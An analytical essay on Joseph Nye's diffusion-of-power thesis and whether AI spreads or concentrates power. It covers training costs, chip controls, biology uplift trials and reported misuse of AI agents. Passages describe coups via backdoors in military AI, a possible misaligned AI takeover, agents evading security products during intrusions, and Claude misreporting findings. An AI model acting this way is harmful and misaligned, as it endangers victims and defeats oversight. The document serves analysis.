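# Joseph Nye's diffusion of power thesis and artificial intelligence

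## Nye's argument that cheap information moves power away from states

The diffusion of power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the movement of power from governments to others, including firms, campaign groups, criminals, terrorists and individuals. He set out the idea most fully in *The Future of Power* (2011), where he attributed this shift to cheap computing and communication, and he later applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Nye (1937–2025) taught at Harvard from 1964 and held national security posts under Presidents Carter and Clinton. He also coined the term "soft power" for getting what one wants by attraction, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Joseph Nye obituary* calls this perhaps his most important contribution to scholarship.

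### What moves, and from whom to whom

Nye defines power as the ability to affect other people to get the outcomes one wants. Hard power works through coercion or payment, and soft power through attraction and persuasion. In *Cyber Power* (2010), a paper he drew from the book before it came out, Nye adds that saying an actor "has power" is incomplete without specifying over whom and to do what. For example, a navy that can close a strait may be unable to stop one person from copying its files.

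Nye defines power by results rather than possessions. Herrington (2012) explains in a review of *The Future of Power* that Nye distrusts any count of armies and money because well-endowed states often fail to get what they want. The same caution applies to small actors, since much of the evidence for diffusion concerns what people can now afford rather than whether they get their way.

Nye saw two shifts happening at once. Power transition is the movement of power from one state to another, in this century mostly from West to East. In a talk at Chatham House titled *The Future of Power*, Nye (2011) described this shift as a recovery: Asia produced more than half of the world's output in 1800 and only a fifth in 1900, and its share is now rising again. Power diffusion is the movement of power from states, Eastern or Western, to non-state actors, meaning any person or organisation that is not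 a government. There are many past transitions to learn from, but hardly any cases of diffusion at this speed. In the preface to his book, also titled *The Future of Power*, Nye suggests that diffusion may be the greater threat.

Diffusion in this sense also differs from the spread of a technology. When a tool passes from American companies to a Chinese ministry, any power that went with it has moved to another state, which is a transition rather than diffusion. A tool can even spread to millions of ordinary people and leave their government stronger. For example, Nye told his London audience that Facebook was an almost ideal tool for a Syrian security official who wanted to know who a protestor's friends were.

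### How a fall in price becomes a gain in power

The argument starts from a price. By the end of the twentieth century computing cost about a thousandth of what it had cost in the early 1970s. If cars had become cheaper at the same rate, Nye said in London, one would sell for five pounds. (The figure is a round one. *Cyber Power* also has computing power doubling every eighteen months for thirty years, and twenty doublings come to about a millionfold. Either number will do for the purpose.)

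When a price falls that far, it stops keeping people out. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for a cost that people must meet before they can take part. In another 2011 talk, to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Nye gave the example of a person in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who wanted to speak to Johannesburg, Beijing, Moscow and London at the same time. In 1970 this was technically possible but enormously expensive. By 2011 that person needed only Skype or the entrance fee to an internet café.

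Nye's best example came from his work on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in the Carter administration. One of the great secrets at the time was that the United States could photograph any place on Earth at a resolution of one metre. The capability cost billions of dollars, and only the Soviet Union had anything like it. By 2011 anybody could get a better picture for free on Google Earth. With the cost barrier gone, a campaign group that once would have needed a superpower's help to see a foreign building site could look for itself.

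The argument so far shows that more people can take part. It is harder to show that they get their way, and Nye's examples of this are uneven. WikiLeaks is a good one. Spies have always stolen documents, but cheap storage let one person carry off a huge number of State Department cables on a disc, and the internet made them available worldwide at once. Campaign groups also fit. Nye grants that they rarely have much hard power, but they can now shame a company or a ministry quickly and at little cost, and sometimes they change its policy.

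The attacks of September 11, 2001 fit Nye's argument less neatly. He called them the privatisation of war, because a non-state actor killed more people in America that day than the Japanese state had killed at Pearl Harbor. The hijackers' weapons were airliners, but cheap information played a part in recruiting, training and coordination, which al-Qaeda increasingly did online. Comparing death tolls doesn't show how much difference this made.

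### Why small actors do well in cyberspace

*Cyber Power* applies the argument to cyberspace, which Nye contrasts with the sea. He points out that carrier groups and submarine fleets cost so much that one can still speak of American naval dominance, and that pirates off Somalia can rob a ship but cannot control an ocean. He thinks it makes little sense to speak of dominance in cyberspace, where he credits small actors with three advantages.

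Nye argues that power moves away from states partly because it costs little to act in cyberspace. In 2010 a few hundred dollars was enough to rent a botnet, a network of computers that a criminal has secretly infected and controls together. The renter could flood a company's servers with traffic until they stopped working. A hacker in the Philippines released the "Love Bug" virus, which did $15 billion of damage by the estimate Nye cites.

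Attackers also benefit from anonymity. They can send their traffic through machines in other countries, and many of the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 passed through American servers. If a government cannot tell whether a gang, a hobbyist or a rival state attacked it, it does not know whom to punish. Nye quotes an official American estimate from 2006 that the authorities arrested or convicted only five percent of cybercriminals.

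Nye also describes an "asymmetrical vulnerability", in which the two sides have very different amounts to lose. A lone hacker has invested almost nothing and can disappear and come back, while a bank or a ministry depends on its reputation and on complicated systems that are easy to disrupt. As a large state relies more on computers, it offers attackers more targets.

Nye then sorts the actors in cyberspace into three groups and lists what each can draw on and where each is weak.

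| Actors | Resources | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Infrastructure, education and protection of intellectual property; legal and physical coercion inside their borders; control of access to a large market; agencies and budgets for attack and defence; public goods such as commercial regulation; a reputation for legitimacy and competence | Dependence on complex systems that are easy to disrupt; political instability; loss of reputation |
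| Organisations with structured networks, such as large firms | Big budgets and staffs; economies of scale; freedom to move across borders; control of code and products; brands | Legal action; theft of intellectual property; disruption of systems; loss of reputation |
| Individuals and loose networks | Low cost of entry; anonymity and easy exit; less to lose than their opponents | Coercion, legal or illegal, by any government or organisation that catches them |

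Nye acknowledges that the groups are rough. Two of the three resources listed for individuals in the bottom row protect them from harm, but only until someone finds them. The one weakness listed for individuals is coercion, which the top row lists as a resource.

Governments keep that resource because the internet has a physical layer. Messages cross borders easily, but the servers, the cables and the people who run them are on some state's territory. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese government cut off text messages, international calls and nearly all of the web for 19 million people. It accepted the damage to business to maintain order. The location of servers can also shift leverage between governments. When SWIFT, the company that coordinates money transfers among banks, moved key servers from the United States to Europe, it needed European permission to keep giving data to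 the US Treasury.

Large firms fall somewhere in between. Nye thinks some have more resources than many governments, and he cites Microsoft's 2009 revenue of $58 billion. But firms usually obey local law because they have markets and a legal standing to protect. Yahoo gave way to French courts over what it sent to France because refusing meant fines, possible jail terms and the loss of the market. Firms less often do what Google did in 2010, when it closed its search service in mainland China after a dispute with the government there.

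### The three boards

Nye combined diffusion and transition in one picture by comparing world politics to a game of chess on three boards, one above another. The top board is military power among states, where he saw a single superpower, the United States. The middle board is economic relations among states, where the United States, Europe, China, Japan and others balance one another. The bottom board holds whatever crosses borders outside government control, including flows of money, terrorism, cybercrime, pandemics and climate change, and power there has no poles. A government that plays only on the top board will lose on the bottom one, where an army is of little use and it needs other people's cooperation.

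The thesis is modest in that it places diffusion on the bottom board and does not require non-state actors to have overtaken states on the other two. But the division between the boards may be too neat. The chairman of the London talk, the former diplomat Jeremy Greenstock, objected that Nye had left economic power in the hands of states, when private companies increasingly run the economy without them. Nye accepted much of this. He said Shell's annual sales were fifteen times Jamaica's national product, and he counted that as diffusion too. But he added that companies lack armies and much of the legitimacy of a well-run government, so even a firm that can outdo governments in business is not necessarily more powerful overall.

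### The limits Nye set

Nye spent a good part of *Cyber Power* on the limits of his thesis. He expected governments to remain the strongest actors even as others gained power. "Power diffusion is not the same as power equalization", he wrote. A teenage hacker and a large government can both do considerable damage online without being equally powerful.

The reason is partly technical. Anyone can download a tool kit and disable a poorly defended website. An advanced attack uses an unrepaired flaw, often one the defender does not know about, and finding such flaws takes much more skill. Against a target such as a military communications system, an attacker may also have to break strong encryption or get somebody into the building. In 2010 that took a large intelligence agency. The barrier to entry was therefore low for easy attacks but still high for the ones that might decide a conflict. Small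 actors could not count on keeping even the easy attacks. Nye mentions government experts who expected better encryption and identity checks to reduce those threats greatly within five years.

Nye reasoned that if cheap cyber tools had put destruction within anybody's reach, terrorists should have been using them, but they were not. Each of twenty-two plots that the authorities had broken up since September 2001 involved explosives or small arms. Nye concluded that terrorists had so far found that explosives gave them "more bang for the buck". They used the internet heavily, but to recruit, train and raise money.

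He relied on two explanations, and one may stop being true before the other. The first is that al-Qaeda lacked the skill, which easier tools or a hired expert could supply. The second is that a computer failure does not terrify people or produce striking pictures, and cheaper tools would not change that. Nye expected groups to be more tempted by cyberattacks as they became more capable. Mike McConnell, a former US director of national intelligence, thought they would attack power grids and banks as soon as they knew how.

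Most of the case against equalisation is older than the book. Keohane and Nye, in *Power and Interdependence in the Information Age* (1998), took on what was then the conventional view, that falling costs would level the field between large and small. Robert Keohane was Nye's long-standing co-author, and the two gave several reasons for doubt:

- Economies of scale survive in some kinds of information. A big film industry spreads its costs over a world audience, so they expected American film and television to stay on top.
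- Passing on existing information has become cheap, but producing new information often has not. Intelligence is their example, since the United States, Britain and France can collect far more of it than other countries.
- Those who arrive first often set the standards that later users have to live with, as the Americans did with the internet's system of domain names.

They added that cheap military technology helps small states and terrorists, while the ability to combine sensors, computers and weapons into one system favours the strong. They concluded that the information revolution had, if anything, made power among states less equal.

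The second reason applies to Nye's own satellite example. Google Earth let people look for free at pictures that someone else had paid to take, but they would still have to pay to launch a satellite or to choose what it photographs next.

The 1998 conclusion compares large states with small ones. Keohane and Nye thought the enthusiasts' predictions would prove more accurate on whether states as a whole lose ground to non-state actors. But they added that when information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce, and influence goes to whoever people trust to sort the true from the false. Greenpeace imposed large costs on Shell by campaigning against its plan to dispose of an oil installation in the North Sea, then lost credibility when it had to admit that some of its claims were inaccurate.

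Nye still held these reservations in his World Economic Forum column *Is the information revolution transforming power?* (2013), where he repeated that size still matters. He pointed to Iran, where Twitter embarrassed the government in 2009, but the government still suppressed the opposition the following year.

### Two criticisms

Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), quotes *Cyber Power* as an example of an emerging consensus. He thinks people who hold this view wrongly infer what an attacker would gain from what an attacker could do. Damage from a cyber attack is usually temporary. He asks the reader to imagine that the bombs at Pearl Harbor had only disabled ships for days or weeks. Japan would have started a total war for very little gain, unless it could have invaded America while the ships were disabled. Only an actor with conventional forces can exploit such a disruption,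 as Russia did in Georgia, so Gartzke expects cyberwar to favour the strong over the weak. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), reached a similar view from the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. He argues that such weapons are hard to build and slightly help the stronger side.

Nye had not claimed much more than this about war itself. He too reports that most experts see cyber attack as an adjunct to other weapons. He writes that hit-and-run strikes by individuals are unlikely to cripple a government, but claims that they do serious harm for very little money.

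Gartzke's point about anonymity is a stronger objection to Nye's argument. A victim cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify, and an attacker who proves that the threat is real shows the victim which vulnerability to fix. For Nye, power means getting the outcomes one wants from other people. Anonymity is much more useful for stealing or destroying things than for making a government change its policy.

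Whyte (2015), in *Power and Predation in Cyberspace*, objects that writers such as Nye focus almost entirely on what lesser actors gain from cyberspace. He thinks long campaigns of theft matter more, especially when an established authority organises them, because they reduce a country's capacity to innovate and so its future strength. He cites intellectual losses of more than $338 billion a year. *Cyber Power* had already named the theft of intellectual property by other states and corporations as the highest immediate cost to the United States, and warned that it puts future hard power at risk. But when a government is the thief, power moves from one state to another, which Nye defines as transition rather than diffusion, however cheap the tools.

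## Arguments that AI spreads power and arguments that it concentrates it

When Nye wrote about AI, he worried about many of the same small actors as before, but he did not describe their gains as power diffusion. His first example, in *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), was a false news story about himself. He gave a few words to GPT-3, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, and had a plausible fake in less than a minute. He asked what would happen to democracy once "the average internet user" could use bots to flood political debate in the last days before an election.

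This is close to his old argument about falling barriers, but it takes up a small part of the piece, a review of Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher's *The Age of AI*. Nye discusses the balance of power among states. He expects AI's uneven distribution to affect it, and he counts the seven leading companies by country, three American and four Chinese. In his own terms, he is describing a possible power transition.

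Nye came closer to the thesis in an August 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence and national security*, which the Oman Observer reprinted. He writes that AI "lowers the costs and the barriers to entry" for misfits, terrorists and others who want to do harm. He quotes a warning from the research organisation RAND that bringing back a virus similar to smallpox can cost as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that used the nerve agent sarin in a 1995 attack, and suggests that a modern equivalent could use AI to develop a contagious virus.

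The phrase "barriers to entry" also appears in *Cyber Power*, so the column can reasonably be read as applying the diffusion thesis to AI. But this is an inference, because Nye does not use the term "power diffusion" in either text. The evidence is also thin. RAND's figures compare the price of an attack with the price of a defence but don't show how much of the difference is due to AI, and the cult example is a conjecture about what somebody might do.

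### Using a model and building one

*Cyber Power* argues that small actors benefit from low entry costs, anonymity and having less to lose than their opponents. Whether these advantages carry over to AI depends on whether the small actor uses a model or builds one, because using a model has become cheaper while building one has become more expensive.

The research group Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), estimates that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models write and companies charge for) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight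 months, which is a little over fivefold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

The cost is falling because chips are improving, models are reasoning in fewer words, and developers are training small models to imitate the output of large ones, a method called distillation. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost may be falling more slowly than benchmark results suggest.

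Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds no steady fall in the price of flagship models, although token prices have halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. The reason is that models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. A small actor can therefore count on last year's capability becoming cheap, but this year's may stay expensive to use heavily. Still, Kyle Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and security, that several hundred dollars buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

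Building a frontier model gets more expensive every year, though estimates of the rate differ. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, put annual growth at 3.5 times for training costs and 5 times for compute. But in *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's own database and still put the most expensive run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling each year. Even on this lowest estimate, the cost of entry is rising for builders, while it is falling for users.

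Anonymity also depends on where a model runs. People can run an open-weight model at home without a company watching, but if they use a model on a company's servers, the company receives every request and can keep a record or close their accounts. Chan proposes that the United States and China share examples of what malicious users have typed, which is possible only because the companies can see it. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing for Brookings, expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. That is true of a laptop but much less true of the sites where companies train frontier models, since the largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes.

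The third advantage Nye described was that a lone attacker has little to lose. AI doesn't change this, and it may give attackers more targets as companies and governments come to depend on it. But defenders use AI too. In his 2024 column, Nye lists inspecting computer code for weaknesses and sorting enormous amounts of intelligence data among AI's benefits. Better sorting could make lone attackers easier to catch, and the risk of being caught was the one weakness he attributed to individuals in 2010.

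This asymmetry puts AI developers at a disadvantage. Nye had already named large fixed investments as a vulnerability of corporations, and a frontier developer has more of them than most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that frontier AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. It mentions covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. However, it considers sabotage by rival states, so a developer's vulnerability does not necessarily benefit small actors.

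### Three ways AI could gather power into fewer hands

Cheap use of AI models may favour diffusion, but users still depend on whoever builds the models. A builder decides what a model will refuse to do, who can use it and whether anybody may download it. The case for reconcentration starts from this dependence, which is much like that of Google Earth's users on satellite owners.

**Economies of scale.** Like the film studios in Keohane and Nye's example, a developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to millions of people. As training becomes more expensive, a firm needs more customers to recover the money, and fewer firms can try. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* concludes that, if the trend continues, only the best-funded organisations will be able to finance frontier models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leaders could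 also make a temporary lead last by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using their influence to shape regulation in their favour.

The best reply is that followers catch up cheaply. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If a leading firm stops improving its models, people can soon run equivalent ones on their own computers, so the firm has to keep spending to stay ahead. This reply is strong for tasks that need only a fixed level of skill. For example, if the best model could write a convincing fraudulent email last year, a free one probably can now.

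The argument that followers are only a short time behind works less well in a contest, where the size of the leader's advantage matters. Suppose two groups are on the same growth curve and one is a year ahead. If capability doubles each year, the leader has twice as much as the follower. If growth speeds up to tenfold a year, the same lead gives it ten times as much. A one-year lag is therefore reassuring only while growth is slow enough that a year makes little difference. Followers also depend on some well-funded organization continuing to release open models.

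The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how states can exploit global networks that run through a few central hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. SWIFT, the bank-transfer company, is one such hub, and a bank that loses access to it has trouble moving money abroad.

In AI the obvious hub is the supply of advanced chips. Nye's 2024 column describes how American export controls limit China's access to the chips and the expensive Dutch machines that make them. Falling prices don't help a laboratory barred by these controls, whether it belongs to a ministry or a start-up, because nobody may legally sell to it. The cheap, borderless technology in Nye's examples therefore depends on a physical supply chain that a few governments can close.

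Farrell (2025) himself supplies the main reply in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, which is that the United States is no longer the only country with chokepoints. He quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, and he describes Washington scaling back its own threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple parts of the American economy. Farrell also doubted that AI was about to match humans across the board, but the point about rare earths does not depend on that. The reply is limited because it concerns only how many governments share control. If several governments can each cut the others off, no single one dominates, but a campaign group or a small firm still has no chokepoint of its own.

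Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to do these people's work would let a small group rely on far fewer of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this idea to armed forces. If AI controls the military, a plotter might take it over through a backdoor, instructions planted by an insider or a cyberattack. The plotter could be someone inside the company that supplied the system, as well as a head of state.

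A reader of the *AI-enabled coups* post on the forum LessWrong replied that the plotters would have to trust the AI. They could not easily use people to control it while using it to escape their dependence on people, so a misaligned system might take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious general, but an AI takeover would leave power no more widely spread than the general's coup would. It is more reassuring that a coup of this kind needs a large lead in AI. If courts, legislatures and rival agencies had AI about as good as the plotters', they could use it to detect the plot and resist it. The danger therefore again depends on how long a lead lasts, though a coup may need only a few days. The coup argument is also still a forecast, whereas rising training costs and chip controls already exist.

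### How fear of small actors becomes a case for state control

Many people who believe that AI empowers small groups recommend stronger states in response. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this case most fully. Like Nye's column, it starts with the worry that AI could let terrorists engineer a disease or attack critical infrastructure, which once took the resources of a great power. It argues for controlling AI chips because terrorists would need them, as they would have needed uranium in the nuclear age.

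Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to do three things:

- Know where the high-end chips are, by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building in features that report a chip's location.
- Protect the weights of the most advanced models, meaning the trained parameters that make a model work, so that nobody steals them.
- Give AI companies incentives to detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

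Nye leans the same way in his column. He thinks the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1978 agreement among suppliers to restrain sensitive exports suggest some paths for AI, though he notes that AI differs from nuclear technology.

The comparison of chips to uranium fits training a model better than using one. A group training its own frontier model would need a great many chips, and a government that tracked them would have a good chance of noticing. A group that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need that many chips because someone else has already done the training, and no inspector can count the copies of the file. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that open-weight models increase the risk, but tracking chips does little to control a model that has already been released.

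Zheng Lefeng emphasizes this difference in the Brookings collection. He credits the nuclear regime with keeping weapons from non-state actors by controlling materials, holding governments responsible for what happened on their territory and building a consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He doubts that this approach can transfer directly to AI, which is cheap to adopt, easy to copy and already widespread in civilian business. He would rather see many countries cooperate to prevent the most catastrophic uses than try to deny access to the technology as a whole. Chan wants common guidelines because he worries that if American and Chinese models have different safeguards, malicious users will go to whichever is laxer.

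Even these narrower plans would strengthen governments and companies. If governments set the rules and companies enforce them, each new demonstration of what a lone user can do becomes a reason to give both more control over everybody else. Qi Haotian, another contributor, sees part of the danger. He warns that restrictions could raise the barriers for late-developing economies and widen the gap between countries that have the technology and countries that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives him some reason to worry, since it counts small pariah states as well as terrorist groups among its "rogue actors". It separates the major powers from everyone they distrust, which is not the distinction Nye makes.

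Qi also objects to treating states and non-state actors as separate. Models, data, engineers and cloud services cross borders and pass between institutions. A private company or an individual developer may be subject to a state's rules while supplying the tools that non-state actors use. He concludes that agreements among governments won't be enough without companies and research institutions.

This is a difficulty for Nye's definition as well as for policy, since both require telling whether power ended up with a state or a non-state actor. *Cyber Power* already contained awkward cases, such as the "patriotic hackers" who attacked Estonia in 2007. Nye thought the Russian government seemed to have abetted them while keeping its involvement deniable. The hackers were private people, but it is not clear that Russia lost any power to them. Nye's distinction can still be applied to such cases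 by asking who decides what the actor does and who could stop it, rather than who employs it.

### State or non-state, few or many

Much of the disagreement about AI and power comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether power has moved from states to non-state actors, which is what Nye meant by diffusion. The second is how many people hold it. The word "diffusion" suggests an answer to both, but Nye's definition covers only the first. He counted Shell's enormous sales as an instance of diffusion, for example, even though Shell is a single company.

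| | A few hold the power | Many hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | One or two governments control the best chips and models | Many governments have capable AI of their own |
| **Non-state actors** | A handful of firms build the models and set the terms of use | Individuals and small groups can get their way using cheap or open models |

Power that moves from states to non-state actors counts as diffusion in Nye's sense, even if only a few of them gain it. The MIT Center for International Studies calls this kind of power private authority. The Center argues that large technology companies have taken on tasks that states cannot perform, and that this makes them powerful enough to set rules in their own interest without being accountable for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an extreme case in which almost all power in the world could end up with a single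 country, company or person. If it were a company, governments would have lost nearly all their power to a non-state actor, and Nye's definition would count this as diffusion even though almost nobody would have gained from it.

Reconcentration can happen in either row, even while small actors become more dangerous. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) think a single motivated person with AI might do what once took teams of experts, but they also expect control over AI to pass to fewer actors. These claims are compatible because the first is mostly about the ability to do harm. A person may be able to shut down a hospital's computers and still have no say in what the next model will do, what it will cost or who may use it.

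## What trials and incidents show about individuals and small groups

In a Brookings essay, Kyle Chan suggests that small groups without expertise, or even individuals, may now have capabilities that only armies and large states used to have. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by comparing novices who were given AI with novices who were not. AI companies have described attackers they caught using their models, and evaluators have measured what the models can do on their own.

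A trial can isolate the effect of AI, but its participants mean no harm and their task is a substitute for the real one. The companies' cases involve real attackers, but nobody can observe what they would have done without AI. Tests of a model alone involve no human user.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025 there was good reason to expect AI to help beginners in biology. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. That summer the nonprofit Active Site tested whether novices could use such knowledge in the laboratory.

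In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Seventy-seven could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked individually in a fully equipped laboratory, without written procedures, on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease.

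Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

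The AI group did better on the finer measures. About 69% of the AI group grew human cells to the required standard, against 55% of the internet group, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

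That detail suggests an explanation, which is that much laboratory skill is tacit. People learn it by watching and doing, and a written answer can't supply it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) think this is only part of the explanation. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA assembly task. The task begins with choosing the right pieces from a list, which requires only analysis, so AI should have been good at it.

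On the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces and only 12 finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. (People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.)

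Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. But the reanalysis tested only the models' advice, not what novices would do with better advice when their cells start dying.

Experts predicted these results poorly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records. The median guess was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists guessed 40%, the highest of any group surveyed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After learning the result, the respondents expected only 7% to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, but they answered before Rodriguez and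 colleagues published their reanalysis.

### Novices at a computer

The effect of AI is much larger on tasks that require no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had taken.

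The models were from the same mid-2025 generation as those in Active Site's trial, so newer AI cannot explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. But the DNA-assembly errors also happened on a computer, which complicates this explanation. A likely reason is that a test question already defines the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory must first work out what to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that even on the test questions, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them.

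Planning an attack falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased frontier model at Amazon on 527 people with little scientific training. The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, most of which featured a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with AI help.

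The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria, and biology showed the least improvement of the four fields. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

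Graders rated 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as expert-level instruction or better, yet the chemical plans did not pass the test for material uplift. This suggests that a model can give expert instructions without making its user much more likely to succeed, though the evidence is graders' opinions of plans that nobody carried out.

The newest trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), was much smaller. It gave 20 novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 on a rubric with 14 indicators, and the Beam users 0.4, but one outlier strongly affected the averages. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison group working without AI, which the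 trial did not have.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI to increase both the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed. They think the physical difficulty of carrying out an attack still limits the harm it can do. Their example of a capability that has already spread is drone use by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 attacks in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The capability that spread was a human skill, which people can learn in a war zone but not from a chatbot.

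### Criminals and spies with the same tools

Computer crime requires no laboratory work, so AI should help small actors more there. In August 2025 The Japan Times (2025) reported on a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) in which one hacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

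The following month Anthropic noticed a group using the same tool against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The operators chose the targets and AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators got into only a small number of the targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had found.

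The lone criminal had at least as many victims as the state. But a criminal can target whichever organisations are easiest to break into, while a spy wants particular ones, which are often well defended.

The 2026 cases are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operation took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

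The same publication describes a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its AI agents revised its tools whenever a security product detected them. It stole the complete development kit for a vision system from one drone company, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

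Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It reports that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

These cases are good evidence that small actors can do more, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase comes from AI or how common such cases are. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it can only see what people do with its own models. It also has no comparison group. The ShinyHunters collective had carried out large thefts before, and some of these attackers would presumably have succeeded with older tools, though more slowly.

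The cases also show that a company cannot always control users just because it sees their requests. The criminals stole access keys for AI services from their victims and used one key for about three weeks. At first, they would have looked to the AI company like a paying customer. Anthropic still eventually found and stopped the operations it describes, which it could not have done if the AI had been running on the users' own computers.

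### Whether the gap has narrowed

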